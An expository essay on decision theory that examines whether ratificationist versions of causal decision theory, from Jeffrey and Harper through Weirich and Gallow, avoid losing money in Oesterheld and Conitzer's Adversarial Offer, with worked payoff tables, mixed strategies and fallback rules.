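# Do ratificationist versions of causal decision theory escape the Adversarial Offer?

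## Unstable choices and the ratifiability rule, from 1978 to the 1980s

A seller who can partly predict what a buyer will choose can make money, on average, if the buyer follows causal decision theory, one of the two main philosophical accounts of rational choice. The buyer might avoid this loss by following the ratifiability rule, from the early 1980s, which allows an option only if it would still look best once the buyer supposes that they will choose it.

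Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, described the sale and called it the Adversarial Offer. The ratifiability rule is almost forty years older. Philosophers devised it for puzzles in which someone predicts a choice and sets the payoffs according to the prediction. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if, and only if, she predicted that the chooser would take only that box.

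The two theories differ over which probabilities should weight the outcomes. Let K stand for each way the world might be in respects that the choice cannot influence (the million is in the box, or it is not), and let u(A, K) be the value of doing A when K holds. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses probabilities conditional on the choice, so that the best option is the one whose choice would be the best news:

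V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(A, K)

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks options by causal expected utility, which leaves the choice out of the weights:

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

Skyrms (1990) presents the formulas together in much this form in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. Gibbard and Harper, whose 1978 paper gave CDT its classic statement, weighted each outcome by the probability of a subjunctive conditional ("if I were to do A, S would result"), as Dorst explains in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*. Their method is equivalent to the CDT formula above when the chooser cannot influence the states.

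Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever option the chooser takes. Under the evidential formula, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. For the causal formula, let p be the chooser's present probability that the million is there. Taking only the opaque box is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000 more for any p. So followers of EDT take one box and followers of CDT take two. The two-boxers tend to leave with less money. They usually reply that the million was already there or already absent, and that taking both boxes is better in either case.

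### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT knows what to do and still thinks it right after deciding. The 1978 paper also contains a case where that fails. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him to expect a visit tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, where their appointment had always been. Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, which is filled in weeks ahead using very reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he will be in.

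Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, assigned a value of −100 to meeting Death and 0 to a reprieve.

| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | −100 | 0 |
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | −100 |

Let q be the traveller's probability that Death waits in Damascus. Staying then has a causal expected utility of −100q, and going has −100(1 − q), so staying is better if q is below one half and going is better if q is above it. But q changes as he decides. Deciding to stay gives him strong evidence that the book lists Damascus, so q rises towards 1, the expected utility of staying falls to about −100, and that of going rises to about 0. If he then decides to go, the reverse happens. Each pure option (a definite act, with no randomising) therefore looks worse than the other once he has decided on it.

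For a follower of EDT, the two options are equally bad, at about −100 each, and there is no paradox. If both outcomes of staying in Damascus were worth 5 more, say because the traveller could visit his mother there, EDT would favour staying. The choice would still be unstable under CDT, because surviving in Aleppo is better than dying in Damascus near his mother. Reed Richter argued in 1985 that this shows EDT is the better theory.

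### Jeffrey: the decision and the act

Richard Jeffrey designed the best-known version of EDT to do without causal notions. Newcomb's problem and its relatives persuaded him that the theory sometimes picked the wrong act. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he proposed a repair that also avoided causal notions. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) quotes his slogan: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." On this account, an option is ratifiable if it looks at least as good as every alternative, assuming you will finally choose it.

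Making this precise is awkward for an evidential theorist. Suppose you are certain to do A. What is the value, given that certainty, of doing B instead? If choosing and doing are one event, the question calls for a probability conditional on something impossible. Jeffrey got round this by separating the final decision from the act performed. Someone may decide to confess to a crime and have a stroke before saying a word, so the combination "decides to confess, does not confess" keeps a small positive probability. Write A* for the final decision to do A. In Sobel's reconstruction, A is ratifiable when

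Des(A | A*) ≥ Des(B | A*) for every alternative B,

where Des(B | A*) is the evidential expected value of performing B, worked out after you have become certain that you decided on A.

Jeffrey tried the test on the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each choose whether to confess. The outcomes are −4 each if both confess, −1 each if neither does, and, if only one confesses, 0 for him and −10 for the other. A prisoner who thinks the other will almost certainly do as he does expects about −1 from silence and −4 from confession, so plain EDT favours silence. But if he is certain that he has decided to confess, he can infer that the other has very probably confessed too, and a last-minute slip of his own would not change that inference. Confessing is then worth about −4 and silence about −10, so confession passes the test. If he is instead certain that he has decided on silence, silence is worth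 about −1 and confession about 0, so silence fails. Jeffrey's test therefore gives the same answer as CDT without mentioning causes.

Confession is the ratifiable choice only if one prisoner's failure to carry out his decision doesn't make the other's failure more likely. Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which whatever stops one prisoner from carrying out his decision is likely to stop the other as well. Each prisoner's act is then evidence about what the other will do, even to someone who knows the decision, so silence is ratifiable and confession is not. Jeffrey still thought confession was the right choice. By Sobel's account, this variant turned Jeffrey against the ratifiability doctrine while he was finishing the book that presents it.

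Sobel found van Fraassen's matched accidents hard to believe and offered a more everyday counterexample. A cinemagoer is nearly sure that the popcorn stand has sold out. He also believes that the screen flashes a subliminal signal when, and only when, there is popcorn, and that he will go for some only if the signal reaches him. Suppose he is certain that he has decided not to go. Learning that he was going after all would still be strong evidence of popcorn, so given that decision, going looks better than staying in his seat. Staying is therefore unratifiable in Jeffrey's sense, while going is ratifiable, even though he is nearly certain that there is no popcorn to buy.

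### Harper's causal version

Harper kept Jeffrey's supposition and dropped the gap between decision and act. His test first lets the choice count as evidence about the world, then compares the options causally against the world so described:

U_A(B) = Σ P(K | A) · u(B, K)

U_A(B) is the causal expected utility of B, calculated with the credences of someone who has learned that she will choose A. Option A is ratifiable if U_A(A) is at least as great as U_A(B) for every alternative B. This definition doesn't require a probability conditional on an impossible combination, because the states stay fixed when B replaces A. Skyrms uses an equivalent definition, which became the usual one. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. Someone who supposes that she will take only the opaque box is almost sure that it contains the million, and on that supposition taking both boxes would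 bring her $1,000 more.

Under the full rule, an agent first discards every option that is not ratifiable, then chooses from the rest one with the highest unconditional causal expected utility, the ordinary U(A) with no supposition about the choice. The second step is needed in the popcorn case, where going and not going are both ratifiable under Harper's definition, since each looks best to someone who has learned that he will do it. The cinemagoer then chooses by his present beliefs and keeps his seat.

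Orthodox CDT, which applies U(A) to the beliefs held before deciding and stops there, has no first step, and the two rules can disagree. Harper defended putting ratifiability first on the ground that whoever commits himself to an unratifiable option thereby acquires evidence that the commitment is irrational. He admitted that this was the radical part of his proposal. A game that he took from Skyrms shows how radical. A player picks one of three shells after a very good predictor has placed the money:

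| | Predicted: shell 1 | Predicted: shell 2 | Predicted: shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Take shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Take shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

Shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure option, because a player who expects to take shell 2 would prefer shell 3, and vice versa. A rule that allowed only ratifiable pure options would have her choose shell 1 for ten cents, when either of the other shells guarantees at least ten dollars. Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, considers this kind of case the most serious objection to the ratifiability rules of the period.

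Harper's solution was to add mixed strategies, in which the player chooses the probability of carrying out each pure option. If she takes shell 2 with probability two thirds and shell 3 with probability one third, and assigns the same probabilities to the predictor having foreseen each, then both shells are worth about $73.33 to her and she has no reason to switch. That mixture is ratifiable too, and it is chosen at the second step unless she begins more than 99.86% sure that the predictor foresaw shell 1.

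### The coin, and what Death can foresee

The same move settles Death in Damascus. Let M be the mixed strategy of tossing a fair coin and staying on heads. Suppose the traveller learns that he will choose M, and as a result thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Then staying and going are each worth −50, and so is M, which is an average of the two. No alternative does better, so M is ratifiable. It is the only ratifiable option, so by Harper's rule the traveller should toss the coin.

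Harper's argument so far depends on the assumption, which he states openly, that Death can predict which mixture the traveller chooses but not how the coin falls. If Death could also predict the coin, tossing it would not help the traveller. Death would wait in Damascus on foreseeing heads and in Aleppo on foreseeing tails, and the traveller would face −100 either way.

Richter thought a second example was damning for CDT. Two partners each choose option 1 or option 2, and each expects the other to do as he does. Each receives 10 if both choose option 1, 100 if they choose differently, and −1,000 if both choose option 2. Richter thought option 1 the obvious choice, but it is unratifiable, because someone who is sure that his partner will choose option 1 does better with option 2. Harper replied that each should choose option 1 with probability 0.9244. If both do so using independent chance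 devices, the expected payoff is 16.8 each, compared with 10 if both simply choose option 1. Harper's reply seems right for this example, because the unstable pure option really was inferior to the mixture.

How the predictor responds to a mixture matters more than Harper's discussion suggests. When the traveller gets 5 extra points for staying, Harper again prescribes half and half, now worth −47.5, assuming that Death would meet any lopsided mixture by heading for the likelier city. If the traveller's beliefs about Death instead match his own mixture, as in Richter's game, then at half and half staying is worth −45 and going −50. The half-and-half mixture therefore fails the test, while a mixture that gives staying a probability of 0.525 passes. Both mixtures are worth −47.5, so the traveller loses nothing by the difference. But when a predictor is hostile to randomising, the way it responds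 to mixtures can determine whether any option is ratifiable.

What if the traveller has no coin? Harper's answer draws on a model of deliberation by Brian Skyrms, in which a person's inclinations are themselves evidence that he feeds back into his reasoning. Say the traveller leans towards staying, with probability 0.6, and thinks it 0.6 likely that Death has foreseen as much. Staying is now worth −60 and going −40, so he shifts some probability towards going and calculates again. One of Skyrms's formulas for the size of the shift is

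new P(A) = (k · P(A) + cov(A)) / (k + Σ cov),

where cov(A) is the amount by which A beats the average of the options weighted by his present inclinations (zero if it does not beat it), the sum runs over all the options, and k measures caution. With k at 100 his probability of staying goes from 0.6 to 0.536, then to 0.516, and on towards one half. There it stops, since neither city looks better. With k at 1 he overshoots on the first step, to about 0.05. In an appendix to Harper's later survey of these problems, *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* (2022), Skyrms proved that in cases built like Death in Damascus any continuous process that always moves towards the better-looking option ends at the mixture.

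Harper concluded from this that a traveller whose reasoning returns him to one half whenever he drifts has turned himself into a chance device. If someone forced him to choose, or if he chose on a whim, he would in effect carry out the half-and-half mixture without a coin.

This is the weaker half of the case for mixed strategies. Death has no basis for predicting a fair coin, but a man's wavering happens in the mind that Death has been reading successfully. An observer who knows the man well enough may still be able to predict his choice when he is evenly torn. Schwarz, who has defended treating indecision as a kind of mixed option, later acknowledged that this becomes implausible when someone can predict how the indecision will be resolved.

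### The price of a coin toss

Even with a real coin, the mixture passes the test only by a tie, since staying and going are each worth as much as M on the supposition that the traveller chooses M. In a 1992 paper, Gibbard called such a strategy "weakly self-ratifying" and thought it strange to require it of anyone, because a traveller who expects to toss the coin has no reason, by his own expected utilities, to toss it.

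Any penalty for tossing the coin, however small, breaks a tie of this kind. Suppose the traveller loses one point by tossing. On the supposition that he will toss the coin, tossing is worth −51, while simply staying or simply going is worth −50. The mixture is therefore no longer ratifiable, and since the pure options already weren't, no ratifiable option remains. Halpern credits this objection to Richter (1984) in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (2018), which gives conditions under which some option must be ratifiable.

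Harper's rule gives no instruction for cases where nothing is ratifiable. He regarded such cases as "genuinely pathological" and had no qualms about a theory that recommends nothing in them. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, objected that the world might be deterministic, or the penalty for randomising heavy, and that some choices in such cases are still plainly more sensible than others, so a general rule ought to identify them. Halpern adds that randomising takes mental effort, so a small penalty for it is not unusual. He seems right, and if charging a penny for a coin toss is enough to make the rule fail, it offers only fragile protection against an opponent who sets the prices.

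Skyrms mentions a possible fallback rule, which he attributes to Wlodek Rabinowicz. Under this rule, which is orthodox CDT again, someone who sees that no option is ratifiable may as well take the one with the highest current expected utility and put up with the regret. This does the traveller no special harm, since he has to be in one of the cities and Death is probably waiting in whichever he chooses. But a return to orthodox CDT could be expensive for a buyer in a shop, who is free to buy nothing.

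In a footnote to the same paper, Skyrms lists reasons why tossing a coin could fail to give the chooser a ratifiable option. The chooser might lose something by randomising, or the predictor might foresee either that the chooser will randomise or what the outcome will be. He concludes that the existence of a ratifiable option is "not something that we are entitled to take for granted."

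## The Adversarial Offer of 2021 and the buyer who cannot randomise

Oesterheld and Conitzer designed a case that is as unstable as Death in Damascus, but in which the chooser can also walk away at no cost. A seller has two boxes, priced at $1 each, and a buyer may take one of them or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. If she expected him to buy nothing, both boxes contain $3. Buyer and seller both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about his average winnings, and he has no means of randomising whose outcome she could not foresee. After the price, his winnings are:

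| | Predicted: box 1 | Predicted: box 2 | Predicted: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box the buyer chooses, there is a 0.75 probability that the seller predicted the choice and left that box empty, and a 0.25 probability that it contains $3. The seller charges $1 and pays out an average of 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so she gains $0.25 per sale on average and the buyer loses the same amount. A follower of EDT therefore values buying either box at −$0.25 and declines.

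For a follower of orthodox CDT, let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities, before he decides, that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and nothing. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted box 1, and likewise for box 2, so

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂
P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so they cannot both be below one half. At least one box is therefore worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more to him. Declining is worth nothing, so he buys.

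The proof works for any beliefs about the prediction. Suppose the buyer thinks the probability is 0.6 that he was predicted to buy box 1, 0.3 that he was predicted to buy box 2, and 0.1 that he was predicted to buy nothing. He then expects to gain $0.20 from buying box 1 and $1.10 from buying box 2, so he buys box 2. Once he has paid, his estimate drops to the seller's, because his purchase is evidence that the box is empty. He could have foreseen this drop before he bought the box.

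Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can say that the predictor gave them a worse set of boxes and that they took the most money they could. That defence is harder to use here, because the buyer could have declined to buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that any decision theory does badly against someone who rewards people for following a rival theory. But missing a reward is different from handing over money you were free to keep. Other people also have a reason to set up the Adversarial Offer, which they don't have in Newcomb's problem.

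### How well the seller has to predict

The seller doesn't need to be right three times in four. If she knows that the buyer will take one of the boxes, she can guess which and be right half the time. Suppose she does slightly better, with accuracy ½ + e, and puts a prize of x dollars in the box she expects him to leave.

The buyer values at least one box at x/2 − 1 or more, which is positive when x is above $2. The seller pays out the prize with probability ½ − e, so her average gain is 1 − (½ − e)x, which is positive when x is below $2/(1 − 2e). So if the prize is between $2 and $2/(1 − 2e), the buyer buys and the seller profits on average.

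With e = 0.05, the seller predicts correctly 55% of the time, and the prize can be anything between $2 and about $2.22. If she sets it at $2.10, the buyer expects to gain at least $0.05 from buying one of the boxes, while the seller earns an average of $1 − 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.055 per sale. The original offer has e = 0.25, so the upper limit is $4.

The range disappears only when e is zero, so a buyer who follows orthodox CDT is safe only if he is completely unpredictable, which people usually are not. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. Such programs learn from a player's earlier moves. A seller who meets a buyer once has less evidence, but she needs only a small edge. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and she has its source code, she can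 run it in advance and predict it perfectly.

A defender of CDT might answer that someone so predictable is not really following CDT, because CDT would require him to outwit the seller or behave erratically enough to defeat her. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that on this view no deterministic program with known code could follow CDT, however it worked. That implication seems reason enough to reject the defence.

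### Paying on Monday to avoid Tuesday

One buyer in four finds $3 in his box and makes a $2 profit, so buyers lose money only on average. The two theories differ on which average should guide a choice, and a follower of CDT can insist that, by the correct calculation, the box was worth more than it cost. This reply would be harder to make if the loss were certain.

A seller might guarantee a loss by letting the buyer reverse his purchase for a small fee, since he regrets it once he has bought. But a buyer who foresees that he will pay the fee may not buy in the first place. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore put the extra choice before the sale. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday, on the usual terms. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. She does not predict whether he will pay, and he cannot commit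 on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. He knows all of this, and he could keep all his money by refusing both offers.

Under orthodox CDT, he should pay. On Monday he cannot choose what he will do on Tuesday, so he forecasts it as he would forecast anyone else's behaviour. He knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and so will buy a box, though he may not know which one. Whichever box he buys will contain $3 with probability 0.25. Letting Tuesday's offer go ahead is therefore worth −$0.25, and cancelling it is worth −$0.20.

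He then loses 20 cents whatever is in the boxes, so Oesterheld and Conitzer call the arrangement a Dutch book, a set of deals that the agent finds acceptable and that guarantee him a loss. The single offer would be a Dutch book only if the seller never predicted wrongly. Some philosophers would not call a scheme a Dutch book if the bookmaker knows more than the customer. A third party could meet that objection by making the prediction and filling the boxes, and the seller could then sell them without looking inside.

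Tuesday's choice causes the trouble. A buyer who followed EDT on Monday but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the 20 cents.

Followers of CDT already accept that their plans can change over time. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines them, they would pay to commit themselves to taking one box, because the commitment would influence what she puts in it. Afterwards they take both, because they can no longer influence the contents. The buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. His view of the purchase changes only because it has become his present choice.

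He could instead adopt a modified CDT and follow on Tuesday whatever policy he would have committed himself to on Monday. A policy of buying nothing is 20 cents better than a policy of opting out, whatever the seller predicted, so he would never pay to opt out. This removes the certain loss, but he still loses money on average in the single offer. That offer involves only one decision, so planning ahead doesn't stop him from buying a box.

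### Testing the three options

Would the ratifiability rule have stopped him? To apply it, we need the beliefs he would have on learning his own choice, and these depend on how the seller goes wrong. Suppose her errors split evenly, so that each of the two wrong predictions has probability 0.125. A seller with a copy of the buyer's program could produce these odds by running it and then, one time in four, replacing the result with one of the other two options at random. The three options then have these causal expected utilities:

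| If he learns that he will | Box 1 | Box 2 | Declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | $1.625 | $0 |
| Buy box 2 | $1.625 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Decline | $1.625 | $1.625 | $0 |

In the first row, box 2 contains money if the seller predicted box 1 or nothing. This has probability 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875, so the expected gain from buying box 2 is 0.875 × $3 − $1 = $1.625. Box 1 contains money only if her prediction was wrong. A buyer who expects to take box 1 would therefore rather take box 2, or even decline, than take box 1. In the third row, the seller probably expected him to decline and filled both boxes, so buying either box looks better than leaving. No option is best on the supposition that he chooses it, so none is ratifiable.

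The even split affects these figures but not the result. However her errors were divided, a buyer who expected to take box 1 would value box 2 at between $1.25 and $2, still far above box 1. Declining, the only choice that protects his money, does even worse in the test, because it can't be ratifiable however well or badly the seller predicts it. The proof against orthodox CDT covered every possible set of beliefs about the prediction, including those of a buyer who has just learned that he will decline, so some box always looks at least $0.50 better to him than leaving.

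Skyrms proved in 1990 that if someone knows she will choose an option with the highest expected utility once her deliberation is over, and knows how she would break any tie, she can be sure that her choice will be ratifiable. Since no option is ratifiable here, a buyer who has to settle on a pure option cannot know both of these things about himself. He may be sure that he will buy a box, but if he also works out which one, he has reason to want the other.

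In Jeffrey's version of the test, it matters whether the seller predicts the buyer's final decision or his act. If she predicts the decision, and a last-minute slip gives the buyer no further evidence about her prediction, Jeffrey's test agrees with Harper's. A buyer who is certain that he has decided on box 1 values that box at −$0.25, and values box 2 at $1.625 if his hand slips and he takes it instead. The same calculation for the other two decisions gives the rest of the table.

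If the seller predicts the act itself, slips included, then buying a box is evidence that it is empty, whether or not the buyer intended to buy it. Buying either box then has an expected value of −$0.25 whatever we suppose the buyer has decided, so declining is ratifiable after all. But van Fraassen's variant of the prisoner's dilemma has the same feature, so anyone who uses it to defend the claim that declining is ratifiable must accept that silence is ratifiable in that variant.

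### What to do when nothing is ratifiable

With no ratifiable option, the buyer's result depends on the fallback rule. The right rule is still an open problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

Skyrms's fallback, which he took from Rabinowicz, is to return to orthodox CDT. Halpern takes a similar view, though he does not think that choices must always be ratifiable. He would choose the best act by CDT's standards and regard it as the right choice even if regret follows. In the Adversarial Offer, that means buying a box and losing $0.25 on average. The ratifiability requirement therefore does not protect a ratificationist who adopts this fallback, and he also pays the 20 cents on Monday.

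J. Dmitri Gallow (2020) and David Barnett (2022) proposed a newer approach, which grades options by how close they come to being ratifiable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an option's grade in a choice between two is its own value minus its rival's, both calculated on the supposition that you choose that option, and the option with the higher grade wins. The buyer has three options, so whether the rule favours buying depends on how one extends it. If we compare box 1 with declining as a pair, buying falls $0.25 short of its rival and declining falls $1.625 short, so buying wins. But if we compare each option with the best of all its rivals, box 1 falls $1.875 short, because box 2 now counts against it, and declining wins.

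Other fallbacks would have him decline and break even. They need a better justification than that declining is safe, because by his own causal calculation he is turning down an expected gain of at least $0.50. Weirich offered a rule with a justification in 1986. It discards an option if someone who expects to choose it would prefer a rival, and no chain of further preferences of this kind leads from the rival back to the option. It then selects the remaining option with the highest value conditional on choosing it. In Newcomb's problem it discards taking one box, because someone who expects to take both would not prefer taking one. In the Adversarial Offer, someone who expects to decline would rather buy box 1, but someone who expects to buy box 1 would rather decline. Every chain leads back, so all three options remain, and the rule selects declining because its conditional value is $0,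 against −$0.25 for buying either box. The same reasoning protects the buyer at any price and prize that would give the seller a profit on both boxes.

Weirich justifies the rule by distinguishing two goals, bringing about the best consequences in the circumstances and having the best life overall, including whatever past goes with the choice. The first has priority, but when pursuing it gives the agent a reason to abandon each option in turn, the second determines the choice. A strict follower of CDT may object that the second goal brings back EDT's standard, which he rejected in Newcomb's problem. He might reasonably accept it as a tiebreaker when causal reasoning can't settle the choice. But he would have to limit it to cases with no ratifiable option, because in Skyrms's shell game Weirich's rule selects shell 3 for $20 even though shell 1 is ratifiable.

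Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer could also decline if he considered several sets of probabilities and judged each option by the set that is worst for it. If he uses the three rows of the table, either box is worth −$0.25 at worst and declining is worth $0. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that brings $1,000 more whatever the probabilities. But the two boxes on sale are roughly opposite sides of one bet, because whenever one is empty the other is full, and some philosophers think a rational person must always accept one side of such a bet. The method also helps only a buyer whose beliefs really are that indefinite. If he used it everywhere, he would turn down many good bets out of caution.

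Harper's own rule gives no advice when no option is ratifiable. In one sense this escapes the argument against orthodox CDT, which was that the theory tells a buyer to make a losing purchase. But the buyer still has to do something, and the seller's profit depends on what he does, whatever theory he holds. If half of a hundred such buyers take a box on impulse, she earns $12.50 in total on average.

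Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, sets out positions a theory might take on such cases: every option is forbidden, the theory has no verdict, it is indeterminate which options are permissible, or some backup rule applies. Only a backup rule could favour declining. If every option is forbidden, the buyer makes a mistake whether he takes a box or leaves. Schwarz wants a decision theory to work as instructions for building an ideal agent, and he writes that "the instruction should not fall silent whenever there is no ratifiable option." By that standard, a theory that gives no advice does not escape the Adversarial Offer. Although it does not recommend a losing purchase, the buyer could still make one.

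The gap can even make him lose money for certain. Suppose on Monday he gives probability q to buying a box on Tuesday, because no rule settles the matter. Tuesday's offer is then worth −$0.25q to him, so paying $0.20 to cancel it looks better if q is above 0.8. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, agrees that a buyer who expects to buy should pay in that case. A buyer who is sure his fallback rule will make him decline on Tuesday has no reason to pay.

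## Ratification by coin toss, and the seller who punishes it

A coin gives the buyer the ratifiable option he lacked, provided that the seller cannot foresee how it lands. Let M be the mixed strategy of tossing a fair coin, then buying box 1 on heads and box 2 on tails. The seller's 75% accuracy can now apply only to definite choices, because against M she has to guess. Suppose she is equally likely to guess either box, and puts $3 in the other one. Each box then contains money with probability one half, so

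U_M(box 1) = U_M(box 2) = 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

M is an average of the two purchases, so it is also worth $0.50. Declining is worth nothing, so M is ratifiable. The seller loses an average of $0.50 per sale.

The buyer would average $0.50 by tossing a fair coin even if the seller guessed unevenly. If she guessed box 1 six times in ten, box 1 would be worth $0.20 to him and box 2 $0.80. But tossing the coin would no longer be ratifiable, because he would rather just buy box 2.

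A ratificationist who can toss a coin will always buy, because no ratifiable mixture includes a chance of declining. To include one, the buyer would have to think declining at least as good as buying either box, which requires each box to contain money with probability at most 1/3. The two probabilities would then add up to at most 2/3, but they must add up to at least 1 because the seller leaves at most one box empty. The buyer is willing to randomize between the two boxes only if they are equally likely to contain money. Each probability is then at least 1/2, so he expects to gain at least $0.50.

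If the seller can partly foresee the coin, let g be the probability that she correctly guesses which box he will end up with. His average gain is (1 − g) × $3 − $1, which is positive only when g is below 2/3. A smaller prize lowers this threshold. At the $2.10 prize in the earlier example, it is about 52.4%.

A partly predictable coin also makes it harder to say what a mixture is worth. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) illustrates this with Tom and Tim, brothers from an animal shelter who are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. An even bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is an even bet that he is a dog. But if you have to bet on "dog" when Tom is a cat and on "cat" when Tom is a dog, you always lose. You can't value this arrangement by averaging the two fair bets, because the fact that selects your bet is also evidence that it will lose.

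The same goes for a toss that the seller foresees. Suppose g is 0.6 and her wrong guesses always name the other box. A buyer who learns that he will toss the coin thinks either box equally likely to be full, so buying one outright is worth $0.50 to him. Tossing is worth only 0.4 × $3 − $1 = $0.20, so it would make him money but isn't ratifiable. If g is 0.75, tossing is worth −$0.25. The usual method, which Skyrms used, values a mixture as the average of its parts. That gives $0.50 for the toss in both cases, so a buyer who relied on it would approve a losing purchase in the second. Plommer's calculation is better, but it means the ratificationist needs a coin that the seller can guess no better than chance, even though a somewhat more predictable coin would still be profitable.

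### Why orthodox CDT does not ask for the coin

Orthodox CDT uses only the beliefs held before deciding, so choosing between options with an unpredictable coin is worth the average of their values, which can never exceed the value of the best option. The buyer in the earlier example expected to gain $0.20 from box 1 and $1.10 from box 2. Tossing a fair coin between them is worth $0.65 to him, so he buys box 2.

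The buyer is indifferent between tossing a coin and picking a box only when the boxes are tied, and even then CDT does not require him to toss. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he could break ties alphabetically and still follow CDT. A seller who knew this could predict his choice and leave that box empty.

A tie is also easy to break. Suppose box 1 always contains an extra $0.01. A buyer who thinks the two predictions are equally likely values box 1 at $0.51 and box 2 at $0.50, so he buys box 1. If the seller predicts this, box 1 contains only the extra $0.01.

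Under the ratifiability rule, the extra cent can't settle the matter in this way, because a buyer who expects to take box 1 still prefers box 2. Suppose the seller's guesses follow the probabilities of his mixture, and let s be the probability with which he buys box 1. The boxes are equally attractive when

3(1 − s) + 0.01 = 3s

so s is about 0.5017, and either box is then worth $0.505. The ratifiability rule adjusts the mixture to restore the tie, whereas orthodox CDT simply takes the extra cent.

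### Punishing a coin toss

The seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise. She doesn't need to know how the coin will land. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that the decision to consult a coin should be as predictable as any other decision. In the original 1969 statement of Newcomb's problem, the predictor likewise leaves the second box empty if he foresees a deliberately random choice.

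Suppose she now predicts whether the buyer will buy box 1, buy box 2, toss a fair coin between them or decline. She is right three times in four, and her errors are spread evenly over the other three possibilities. The options have these causal expected utilities:

| If he learns that he will | Box 1 | Box 2 | Toss | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.50 | $1.50 | $0.50 | $0 |
| Buy box 2 | $1.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |
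| Toss | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | $0 |
| Decline | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 | $0 |

In the third row, box 1 contains money only if she wrongly predicted that he would buy box 2 or decline. The probability of that is 1/6, so the box is worth $0.50 but costs $1. A buyer who expects to toss the coin would therefore rather decline, and one who expects to decline would rather buy. If she recognises lopsided mixtures and mixtures with some chance of declining equally well, they fail in the same way, because each carries some chance of paying $1 for a box that is probably empty, and he has no ratifiable option left.

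This shows only that ratificationism no longer recommends any option. The buyer need not lose money, and Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that even orthodox CDT may now tell him to decline. Their original argument relied on his knowing that at least one box was full. Let r be his probability, before deciding, that the seller predicted randomising, and p₀ his probability that the seller predicted declining. The probabilities of money in the two boxes now add up to 1 + p₀ − r, which can be well below 1. If r is 0.6 and he thinks each purchase was predicted with probability 0.2, either box is worth 0.2 × $3 − $1 = −$0.40, so he declines. If r is only 0.1 and the probability for each purchase is 0.45, either box is worth $0.35 and he buys. A ratificationist who falls back on orthodox CDT therefore breaks even or loses money depending on what he believed beforehand.

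A seller who knew those beliefs could raise the prize enough to make a box worth buying. If she offers the buyer with r at 0.6 a prize of $5.50 instead of $3, either box is worth 0.2 × $5.50 − $1 = $0.10 to him, and he buys one. If she predicts correctly nine times in ten, she pays out at most $0.55 on average and keeps at least $0.45. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention this scheme as an alternative to their simpler one, in which the seller watches for the coin.

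### A seller who can see the coin

In the simpler scheme, the seller fills the boxes as usual, based on which box, if any, she expects the buyer to end up with. If she then sees him toss a coin, she takes the money out of both. Tossing the coin causes the boxes to be empty, so even a strict causal theorist must count the loss. If she always notices, tossing and buying is worth −$1, so no follower of CDT will do it.

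Declining now beats tossing, and the other options fare as they did in the original offer. No option is ratifiable, so a ratificationist who falls back on orthodox CDT buys a box and loses $0.25 on average. A ratificationist whose fallback rule selects declining, as Weirich's does, still avoids this loss.

The seller doesn't need to watch closely, because tossing the fair coin was ratifiable only by tying with buying either box outright. If she notices one toss in a hundred, then on the supposition that the buyer will toss, buying either box outright is worth $0.50, while tossing is worth 0.99 × $1.50 − $1 = $0.485. Tossing is still profitable, but it falls a cent and a half short of being ratifiable. If he then falls back on orthodox CDT, tossing again looks worse than the better box, so he buys that box outright and loses 25 cents on average instead of gaining 48.5. Of all the variants,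 this one seems the most damaging to ratificationism with that fallback, because the theory leads him to reject a profitable option.

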